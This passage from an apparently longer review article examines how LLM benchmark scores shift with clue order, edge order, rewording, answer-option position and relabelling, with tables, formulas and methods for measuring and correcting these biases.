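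*RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the clues in puzzles about family relations and seating plans. The accuracy of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 42.5% to 35.8% on the family puzzles and from 17.7% to 14.0% on the seating puzzles. The paper attributes this to the model's reliance on brittle sequential heuristics, but the drop could equally be due to the extra work of solving a puzzle with shuffled clues. Adding an irrelevant, misleading sentence raised the family score by 2.74 points, so small differences on this test deserve little weight.

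### Edges in breadth-first and depth-first order

A list of edges can also come in a more or less helpful order. A breadth-first list gives the edges at a starting node, then those one step further out, and so on, while a depth-first list follows one branch at a time. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, compared these orders with a random one, mainly on GPT-3.5-turbo. These are its accuracies, averaged over five kinds of prompt:

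| Task | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two nodes connected? | 78.4% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| Is there a cycle? | 64.5% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| Find a shortest path | 30.1% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.5% | 42.9% | 52.4% |
| Sort the nodes so that every edge points forward | 46.9% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

Both systematic orders beat the random one on every task. The better of the two tended to be the one that matched a good method for the task. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths, for instance, and breadth-first lists gave the best scores on them. Five open models showed similar but weaker effects. (Ge and colleagues report a 70% gain on shortest paths, but this is relative to the random-order score. The difference is 21 percentage points.)

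Some of the gain may come from lists that give away the answer. Take the five-node graph used earlier, with edges A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. A depth-first list from E can read

(E, D), (D, B), (B, A), (A, C), (C, D).

The first four edges form the path E–D–B–A–C, which visits every node once, so a model that copied the beginning of the list would answer correctly.

Ge and colleagues tested the effect of overlap with the answer on shortest-path problems by listing the edges in order along the correct path. Accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 67.5% for a breadth-first list with the same kind of prompt. Because accuracy stayed well below 100%, they conclude that overlap isn't the only factor and that ordered lists help models understand graphs.

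This argument is weak, because a model can miss an answer that is in plain view. A score of 78.6% doesn't show how much of the breadth-first gain came from overlap. Ordering the edges along the longest path between the two nodes gave about the same result as a random order, so an orderly list helped only when its order suited the question.

Training on graph problems doesn't remove sensitivity to order. Chu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *GraphSOS*, put the nodes and edges of their test graphs in ten random orders. Scores fluctuated for both general models and models trained on graphs, and larger models were not clearly steadier. *GraphSOS* adds a component that generates ten orders and picks the most promising one. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* instead changes how the model tracks position, so that the order of the nodes in the prompt can't affect the output.

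### When shuffling helps

Shuffling raised a score in one case reported by Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, so it must do more than add work. They gave reasoning models lists of either-or statements, such as "either Ana is on the Blue team or Ben is on the Red team". The models had to decide whether all the statements could be true together and, if so, give an assignment that made them true.

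Four models attempted each problem with the statements in the generator's original order and in a random order. The order made a statistically significant difference in all four families of problems. In one family, where pairs of statements force two variables to have equal or opposite values, the models did better after shuffling. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that having related statements side by side had led the models to commit early to a wrong reading.

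The same study varied the wording. Scores were similar across six fixed sentence patterns, on topics such as teams, door locks and room lights. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each statement as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. An automatic check confirmed that nearly all the paragraphs preserved the logic. Es-sebbani and colleagues think the stories made the statements harder to extract rather than harder to reason from.

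### Scoring two versions of the same problem

Jiang and Zhai measured the effects of order and wording separately. Each of their problems names some people standing in a line, compares each person with the next ("Amy is in front of Bob") and asks a yes/no question about the two at the ends. The shortest line has 4 people, and the length doubles up to 1,024. A program shuffles the list of names and the comparisons independently of the true order, so the order of neither reveals the answer. Half the answers are "yes".

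There are 200 matched pairs of problems at each size. The second problem in each pair keeps the question but rewords some comparisons, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffles the names and comparisons. Jiang and Zhai write R for the share of pairs with both answers right, D for the share with both wrong, and U for the share with exactly one right, so the three add up to 1.

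A pair counted in R has two right answers out of two, a pair in U has one, and a pair in D has none. A model gives the same yes/no answer to both versions when it is right twice or wrong twice. Therefore

mean accuracy = R + U/2
invariance = R + D.

GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original prompts with 1,024 people. Among pairs with two readable answers, R was 56.8%, U was 32.7% and D was 10.5%. Its mean accuracy was therefore about 73% (56.8 + 32.7/2), and its invariance was 67.3% (56.8 + 10.5).

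Accuracy on each version doesn't determine R, the share of problems answered correctly in both versions. GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the original prompts and 68.5% on the rewritten ones, so R could be anywhere from 46.0% to 68.5%. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, R would be 0.775 × 0.685, or 53.1%. The actual figure is only slightly higher, so at this size, getting one version right was a poor predictor of getting the other right.

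Six models took the main test. Here are their results over all nine sizes:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Invariance | Both right (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 85.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 72.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 67.1% | 54.6% |
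| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 57.3% | 33.2% |

The two best models each got at least 94% of the original prompts right for lines of up to 128 people. Comparing answers within pairs is useful because it reveals changes that overall accuracy can miss. GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right in 32.9% of pairs, but the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out, so the difference between its accuracies on the two versions is small enough that it could be chance.

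High invariance can also be misleading, because a model that usually answers "yes" will often give the same answer to both versions without solving the problem. If it answers "yes" with probability q, independently each time, the expected agreement is q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% for q = 0.8. With eight people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both versions 75.3% of the time, although its accuracy was below 60% on each. After correcting for the agreement expected from such a bias, Jiang and Zhai found that the model's average agreement over all sizes was no better than chance.

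Some disagreement is random because the model samples each answer. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-4.1 the original prompts a second time, its answers matched 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% between the two versions of the prompts.

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge several limits. Because a model can answer by looking up one person at an end of the line, a longer line tests how it handles a longer prompt, but not necessarily how many steps it can reason through. Failures show that a model's reasoning ability is not fully reliable, but no finite number of successes can prove that it is. The figures for invariance and R also leave out pairs with an unreadable answer.

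### Reshuffling compared with rewording

The rewritten prompts changed both order and wording, so Jiang and Zhai also tested each change separately. The table gives accuracy on the second version for the two strongest models, which scored 93.1% and 94.1% on the original prompts.

| Second version | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt again | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Comparisons reshuffled | 93.2% | 93.6% |
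| A quarter of the comparisons reworded | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Half reworded | 90.3% | 84.8% |
| Three quarters reworded | 90.5% | 86.1% |
| All reworded | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1% | 82.9% |

Reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Replacing every "in front of" with "behind" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2.

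This is consistent with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because they moved the rules out of a helpful order, whereas Jiang and Zhai replaced one random order with another. It matters for benchmark design because once a generator randomises the order of its statements, a change of wording can affect scores far more than another shuffle.

Rewording does add a little work, because the model has to reverse "Bob is behind Amy" to compare it with a question about who is in front. The reversal curse can't be the cause, since the fact is in the prompt. The extra work can't explain Jiang and Zhai's results when they described the same lines of people using "left" and "right". The logic was the same, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original left/right prompts, so the new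 words had apparently biased it towards that answer.

Familiar words weren't always necessary. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with an invented comparative, "more zorbic than". But with the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", agreement between versions was close to chance for every model tested, even though the prompt explained that they were opposites. Negation also lowered the invariance of Qwen3.5-27B, from 75.2% to 60.2%, when Jiang and Zhai replaced "Bob is behind Amy" with "Bob is not in front of Amy".

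In a smaller test, Jiang and Zhai gave eight models two versions of each rule-based deduction. They kept the rules in the same order and changed only the phrasing, from "If a and b, then c" to "c holds whenever a and b hold". Each model's average accuracy differed by less than two points between versions, yet the models got exactly one version right in 18.0% to 31.6% of pairs. Some of that instability is random, but Jiang and Zhai didn't repeat identical prompts in this test, so it's unknown how much.

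An early mistake in their generator shows how much an order cue can raise scores. The generator listed the names at the top of the prompt in the order of the line, so a model could answer from the list alone. Qwen3.5-27B, without training on the task, scored 90.5% with this list and 77.3% with the names shuffled. Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on prompts with the ordered list, scored at least 99% at every size up to 2,048 people. With shuffled names, it scored 62.3% on the original version, about five points more than before fine-tuning. Renaming the people wouldn't have exposed this cue, because the list would still have matched the order of the line.

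### Written reasoning and further training

The six models in the main test answered without writing out any reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also ran GPT-5.4 at four effort settings, with these results over lines of 4 to 1,024 people:

| Effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
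| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Reasoning removed nearly all the errors, although at low effort invariance still fell to 78.0% for the longest lines. With 2,048 people, the score at high effort was 94.0% on the original prompts and 65.0% on the rewritten ones. Jiang and Zhai don't attribute this gap to length alone, because they also changed how they rewrote the prompts at that size. In the shorter lines, they reworded only comparisons from the back of the line, while in the longest, each comparison had a 50% chance of being reworded.

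At 2,048 people, low effort had the highest invariance, 82.5%, but its accuracies were only 64.5% and 53.0%. By the formulas above, it gave the same wrong answer to both versions in roughly a third of the pairs.

A model can also run out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. Jiang and Zhai limited Qwen3.5-27B to 24,000 tokens per answer. When it finished, it was right at least 99.6% of the time on both the original and the rewritten prompts. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, it scored 87.0% on the original prompts and 79.1% on the rewritten ones.

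The training experiments used Qwen3.5-9B and kept "in front of" and "behind" out of the training data. Supervised fine-tuning brought the model to 100% on the relations it was trained on but barely changed its front/behind scores. Reinforcement learning did much better, raising accuracy from 55.6% to 81.2% on the original prompts and from 53.3% to 75.1% on the rewritten ones, and invariance from 57.3% to 73.3%. For lines of 256 people or more, agreement was still below what the chance correction predicts.

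Those results come from the better of two training runs, which Jiang and Zhai chose by its performance on the held-out relations. The other run reached an invariance of 67.3% on the front/behind problems. The two kinds of training also used different data and budgets, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better in general.

The reward included a bonus for agreeing with the answers to other versions of the same problem, but the bonus had no effect. The model made four attempts at each prompt, and all the attempts with the same yes/no answer got the same reward, so a group had only two reward values, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The training procedure rescaled the rewards within each group, as DeepSeek's did, so a wider gap between the two values made no difference. Jiang and Zhai then changed the grouping so that the bonus could work, and it raised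 invariance by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, less than the usual difference between runs.

Training raised the rate at which the model repeated its answer to an identical prompt from 64.8% to 93.7%. The gap between this rate and the model's invariance to changes in presentation grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points, so most of the remaining disagreement probably came from the change in presentation rather than random sampling.

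### Agreement and internal representations

Jiang and Zhai also disabled four attention heads in Qwen3-8B that they had identified as carrying information about the answer. Invariance rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original prompts and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the rewritten ones.

The formulas show how both could happen. Before the change, mean accuracy was 62.0% and U was 19.0%, so R was 52.5% and D was 28.5%. Afterwards, mean accuracy was 55.5% and U was 7.0%, so R was 52.0% and D was 41.0%. The model got both versions right about as often as before, so the whole gain in invariance came from getting more pairs wrong on both versions.

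A model's internal state sometimes contains an answer that its output doesn't reflect. On short lines, Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every front/behind question, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity recovered the right answer almost perfectly. Jiang and Zhai suggest that a default towards "yes" was overriding this information. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal for the right answer relative to that default. On rewritten prompts with lines of 256 people, the classifier did little better than chance using the original model's activity. These tests cover one family of models and mostly short lines, and Jiang and Zhai don't regard the results as a complete explanation.

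A model may give the same right answer however a problem's statements are ordered, yet still represent the orders differently. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). Each of the three settings had 100 problems, and each problem appeared in the same 50 orders. For every order, Tao averaged a model's internal state over the problems, then compared the distances between these averages with the variation among problems in the same order.

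The more accurate models tended to separate the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in the three settings. The weakest correlation became inconclusive after Tao allowed for model size, and none of the three correlations shows that representing order improves reasoning. Tao adds that the measure may reflect surface position in the prompt rather than how one rule depends on another.

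## The order of answer options in multiple-choice tests

Some of the models that Jiang and Zhai tested were biased towards answering "yes". In a multiple-choice test, a model can be similarly biased towards a position, such as the first option, or a letter, such as A.

A node's name is part of the problem, so a familiar sequence of names can influence a model at every step of a path. An option letter, by contrast, only labels a finished answer, so a preference for A raises a model's score only if A is correct more often than the other letters.

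### How a preference for A changes a score

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks A on the other 40. Its score depends on how many of those 40 have the correct answer at A:

| Correct answers at A, out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|
| 40 | 100% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 0 | 60% |

With a balanced key, about 10 of the 40 correct answers are at A, and the model scores 70%, the same as if it had guessed at random. Balancing the key fixes the average in this sense, but the individual answers remain unreliable. If someone shuffles the options, about 10 of the 40 will again have the correct answer at A, but they will mostly be different questions. On average, 7.5 answers change from right to wrong and 7.5 from wrong to right, so the score stays at 70%. Balancing also can't recover the points a model loses when it leans slightly towards the right option but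 prefers A more strongly.

When a language model writes a multiple-choice test, it may distribute the correct answers unevenly among the options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B. Nearly all the models underused D.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that position bias can have little effect on scores when correct answers are spread roughly evenly across the positions, as they were in its test. Some models avoided D, but their scores were very close to their averages over four runs that put the correct answer in each position in turn. However, shuffling the options does not stop a model from recognising the correct one without seeing the question (*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, 2026).

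### The first studies

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. One was MMLU, a test with four-option questions on 57 subjects. They moved every correct answer to the same letter and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
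| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama-30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5-turbo in the original order but 3 points ahead when every correct answer was at A.

Option A is normally also the first option, so these results don't show whether a model prefers the letter or the position. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters in one test, so that the first option might be C, and removed them in another. They measured GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, and calculated the standard deviation of the four figures. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that a preference for particular letters was a main cause of the bias, and that preferences for positions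 varied between models and tests.

Without the letters, the model also had to write out the whole option, which may explain part of the fall to 1.0. Llama-30B still had a pronounced bias without letters, so the conclusion doesn't apply equally to every model.

How often each letter is correct in the training text can't fully explain why a language model prefers certain answer letters. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern among Llama models of different sizes, even though these models had the same training data.

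Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported much larger effects. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five benchmarks. They used the correct answers to look for the best and worst order of the options for each question. On a three-option logic test, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the original order, 84.2% with the worst orders and 97.3% with the best. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, 24.6% and 98.7%, respectively.

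A single arrangement chosen in advance would probably not produce such gaps. Even a model that guessed at random, with no preference among the options, would show a wide gap, because trying enough orders produces both a right and a wrong guess for most questions. The gap therefore partly measures how many answers the model is unsure about.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also pointed to uncertainty. They conjectured that order decides the answer when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options, and found that the gap was larger where models made more errors. A majority vote over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 points and GPT-4's by at most 2. Zheng and colleagues objected that this study attributed the bias to position without testing the effect of the letters labeling the options.

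### Correcting for a preference

A tester can cancel out these preferences by asking each question with its options in several orders and averaging the probability the model gives to each option. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option at every letter once.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction called PriDe. It assumes that

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option at that letter.

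A model's score for each answer can be treated as its preference for the letter multiplied by the probability it gives the option based on content alone. This resembles the formula of McCoy and colleagues, in which a common output can win over one that fits the problem better. Suppose a model's letter preference is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of B, C and D. Based on content alone, it gives the option at A a probability of 0.3, the one at B 0.4, and the other two 0.15 each. The products are 0.12 for A, 0.08 for B, and 0.03 each for C and D, so the model answers A. Dividing each product by the letter preference changes the answer to B.

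PriDe estimates a model's preference for each letter by rotating the options on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and averaging the log probability of each letter. Every option appears once at every letter, so the content of the options adds the same amount to each average, and the remaining differences come from the letter preference. Correcting for this preference mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence.

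### How often answers change, and where they go

Two models can choose A equally often for different reasons. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates how often the order of the options changes a model's answer from how strongly the answers that change favour particular letters.

One way to detect order bias is to ask every question in each rotation of its options. A model that picks the same option every time uses each letter once, while a model that always answers A picks a different option each time. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, always answered A when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, so it was right when "heat" was at A and wrong in the other three orders.

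Only questions whose answers change can make the overall use of letters uneven, which gives an exact formula:

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions. The model in the earlier example has a flip rate of 0.4. On those questions it always chooses A, so the skew is 0.433 and the product of the two is 0.173. Another model might change its answer on 80 of the 100 questions, choosing A 62.5% of the time and each other letter 12.5%. Its flip rate is twice as high and its skew is half as large, so the product is also 0.173. Both models choose A 55% of the time overall, but order affects twice as many of the second model's answers.

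Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95), but accuracy was only weakly related to skew (−0.33).

The two factors also show what a correction does. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method that asks each question in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities for each option. These are averages for tests with at least three options:

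| Method | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong option in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

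PriDe reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Reversal reduced the flip rate, partly by making models choose a wrong option more consistently. Jiang and Zhai's experiment with disabled attention heads similarly increased agreement but not the number of problems solved in both versions.

### Training a model to ignore the order

Reinforcement learning can fail to correct a model's preference for option A if it treats each order of the options as a separate problem. If the model always answers A, all its attempts at a given order get the same reward, so a procedure like DeepSeek's assigns each attempt an advantage of zero, which gives the model nothing to learn from.

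Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, instead compare attempts at the same question with its options in five different orders, four rotations and one reversal. Suppose a model always picks A, the correct option is at A in one of the five orders, and the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean reward is then −0.6 and the standard deviation 0.8, so the right answers get an advantage of +2 and the wrong ones −0.5. Their method, PA-GRPO, also rewards a model for choosing the option it chose most often across all the attempts.

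The trained models were tested on all 24 orders of the four answer options. Consistency is the average share of orders in which a model chose its most common option. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small version of MMLU. "Ordinary" means reinforcement learning that treats each order separately.

| Model and test | Consistency before | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, PA-GRPO | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PA-GRPO |
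|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 40.0% | 55.6% | 57.2% | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.2% | 63.2% | 72.4% | 40.4% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 59.9% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TinyMMLU | 68.9% | 77.9% | 81.9% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, TinyMMLU | 79.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 86.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 86.8% |

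Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved much of the improvement. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, PA-GRPO added less than one point of consistency beyond that for any model. For Llama at least, the gains over the untrained model overstate the effect of training, because the untrained model answered directly while the PA-GRPO model wrote out its reasoning. With written reasoning but no extra training, Llama's consistency on TinyMMLU was 74.3%.

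The bonus for agreement had little effect on its own, as Jiang and Zhai had found with their bonus. It raised Llama's consistency on TinyMMLU from 77.9% to 78.8%. Comparing rewards across option orders raised consistency to 79.4%, and combining the two methods raised it to 81.9%.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested the effects of letter and position separately in the trained Llama model. On TinyMMLU, its consistency was 83.8% when only the letters moved and 80.5% when the options moved and kept their letters. Position therefore mattered slightly more than the letter, unlike in GPT-3.5-turbo, though the Llama model had already been trained against both preferences.

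### How large the effect is in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers on MMLU to each letter in turn for eight models with extended reasoning switched off. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter, in percentage points, for six of them:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
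|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually reduced the gap, but giving solved examples sometimes widened it, even for GPT-5.2. The gap also varied by language. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's was at most 3.4 in any of the five languages tested.

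Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as "nearly immune" to position bias, but they tested only two on multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4. Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*. Shuffling the options on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, changed the accuracy of the six larger models by at most 0.3 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before shuffling and 98.7% after, and only five of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. However, order bias is hard to detect in a model that makes so few errors.

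Two small models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were much less stable. Their average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but 25% to 30% of their answers switched between right and wrong. Ku attributes this to randomness because the switches went equally in both directions. That alone doesn't rule out a letter preference, since a model that always guessed A would show the same balance. But the models also chose the letters about equally often, which is better evidence. They were also inconsistent on identical prompts, with one giving the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions and the other on 45%.

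Ok and colleagues measured this randomness in three closed OpenAI models by having them answer 535 MMLU questions with a single letter. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the researchers repeated the prompt and on 1.6% when they reordered the options. The figures for GPT-5.6-terra were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often after reordering (21.0% of questions) than after repetition (16.8%).

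Reasoning can also help a model exploit an uneven answer key if the prompt reveals it. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) gave 13 open models questions and options made of random words, with a random option marked as correct, so an unbiased model should score about 25%. The prompts contained five solved examples, and they moved the correct answers to the same position in the examples and the test questions. Some models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss referred to the answers in the examples when it explained its choice. When they replaced the option letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several models then scored close to 25%, but others still scored around 50%.

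## What a lower score after relabelling does and does not show

When a model does worse on a graph with jumbled node names, it is natural to conclude that it had been relying on the familiar ones. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Relabelling changes the names in a problem but not the problem itself.
2. A model that carries out the intended solution would score the same on both versions.
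3. The model's score falls.
4. Therefore, part of its original score came from the order of the labels.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied similar reasoning to 11 tasks. They changed an assumption behind each task, for example by asking for addition in base 9 instead of base 10, or by swapping the knights and bishops in chess. They expected a model with a general procedure to do about equally well on both versions, and a model with a procedure fitted to the usual conditions to do worse on the altered one. GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on narrow procedures. They added that this inference holds only if both versions of a task are similarly hard.

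### Objections to each step

Relabelling a graph changes the input to a language model and may make it longer, because the name A is a single token and a random ID can take several. The problem itself stays the same, since the edges still determine the answer, unless the labels carry information. For example, if the nodes are years and the task is to find a path from the earliest event to the latest, random names remove facts needed to solve the problem.

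The second premise is the weakest, because a model can use the right method and still make more mistakes with unfamiliar names. Suppose a path takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 96.5% of the time. It finds the whole path 70% of the time (0.965¹⁰). If new names make it misread edges slightly more often, lowering its accuracy to 91.2% per step, its score drops to 40%.

One reply is to choose new names that are no harder to read. Agrawal and colleagues reused the same letters in their jumbled chains, so longer or stranger names can't explain why GPT-3.5 went from solving all of them to solving none. Another is to test whether the model can handle the new version at all. Wu and colleagues did this with very simple questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. But a check like this could easily miss the problem in the ten-step example, where the model still gets 91.2% of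 single steps right.

A measured fall may also be noise. If a model scores 70% on n original items and 40% on n relabelled ones, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) / n) = √(0.45 / n).

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 21 percentage points with ten items per version and 7 with a hundred. A 30-point fall could therefore be chance with ten items per version, but this is unlikely with a hundred. A fall from 70% to 60% needs about 400 items per version to be three times its standard error. Using the same problems in both versions usually makes the comparison more precise, and trying several relabellings guards against one that is unusually hard.

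Finally, a model that relies on familiar orders may still do well on the problems it is given in practice, because people number houses, steps and software versions in order. If so, the original score is a fair prediction for problems of that kind. It still overstates how well the model would do on networks with arbitrary names, and a benchmark presented as a measure of graph reasoning is meant to cover those networks too.

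### Two explanations for the same scores

Suppose a model solves a share a of the items and uses a shortcut on the rest, where the shortcut is right with probability c. Its score is

a + (1 − a)c.

With a = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. If relabelling makes the shortcut useless, c becomes 0 and the score falls to 40%. This assumes the answer is something like a path, which guessing almost never gets right. On a yes/no test, a useless shortcut would still be right half the time, so c would stay at 0.5 and the score wouldn't fall.

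A model with no shortcut could get the same two scores as before, solving 70% of the original items and 40% of the relabelled ones, because the new names make the items harder. In that case, none of its original 70% would come from label order.

Further measurements can tell the two models apart. A tester can run the shortcut rule on the original items, without any model, and sort the items by whether the rule gets them right. The tester can also add cue-conflict items, on which the shortcut leads to a particular wrong answer:

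| Measurement | Model with the shortcut | Model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on original items | 70% | 70% |
| Score on relabelled items | 40% | 40% |
| Score on original items that the shortcut gets right | 100% | 70% |
| Score on original items that the shortcut gets wrong | 40% | 70% |
| Cue-conflict items answered with the shortcut's wrong answer | 60% | 6% |

The middle rows are based on the assumption that the items the shortcut gets right are otherwise no easier than the rest. The 6% comes from assuming that the model without the shortcut gets 60% of the cue-conflict items wrong and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, only one of which follows the familiar order. Both models then score 40% on these items, so a tester can distinguish them only by looking at which wrong answers they give.

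A model's score can fall after relabelling both because the shortcut is gone and because the items are harder. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the original items and gets another 30% right through the shortcut, for a score of 70%. If relabelling removes the shortcut and lowers the share it can solve to 30%, its score falls by 40 points. The lost shortcut accounts for 30 of those points and the added difficulty for the other 10.

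### Letter-string analogies

Researchers have argued over these two explanations for several years in the case of letter-string analogies. In one such problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the task is to say what i j k l should change to. Most people answer i j k m.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students. There were six kinds of change:

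- adding the next letter to a sequence
- replacing the last letter with the one after it
- replacing the first letter with the one before it
- removing a repeated letter
- correcting a letter that is out of place
- sorting the letters

Harder problems also required the solver to apply the rule to a different kind of sequence, such as one in reverse order or "cold, cool, warm". GPT-3 did better than the average student, and the kinds of problem that were hard for students also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (correlation 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had become able to solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them.

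The letter problems in this test all use the ordinary alphabet, which GPT-3 must have seen many times in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore gave it a shuffled alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t n. They also widened the step from one letter to two, so that x y l k became x y l b. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students still did well. The two exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the problem. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3's earlier success came from similar problems in its training data.

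The wider step accounts for some of the fall, because GPT-3 also did worse on most kinds of problem when Hodel and West widened the step but kept the ordinary alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell kept the step at one letter and changed only the alphabet. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also created alphabets of symbols. Every prompt showed the alphabet, even the ordinary one.

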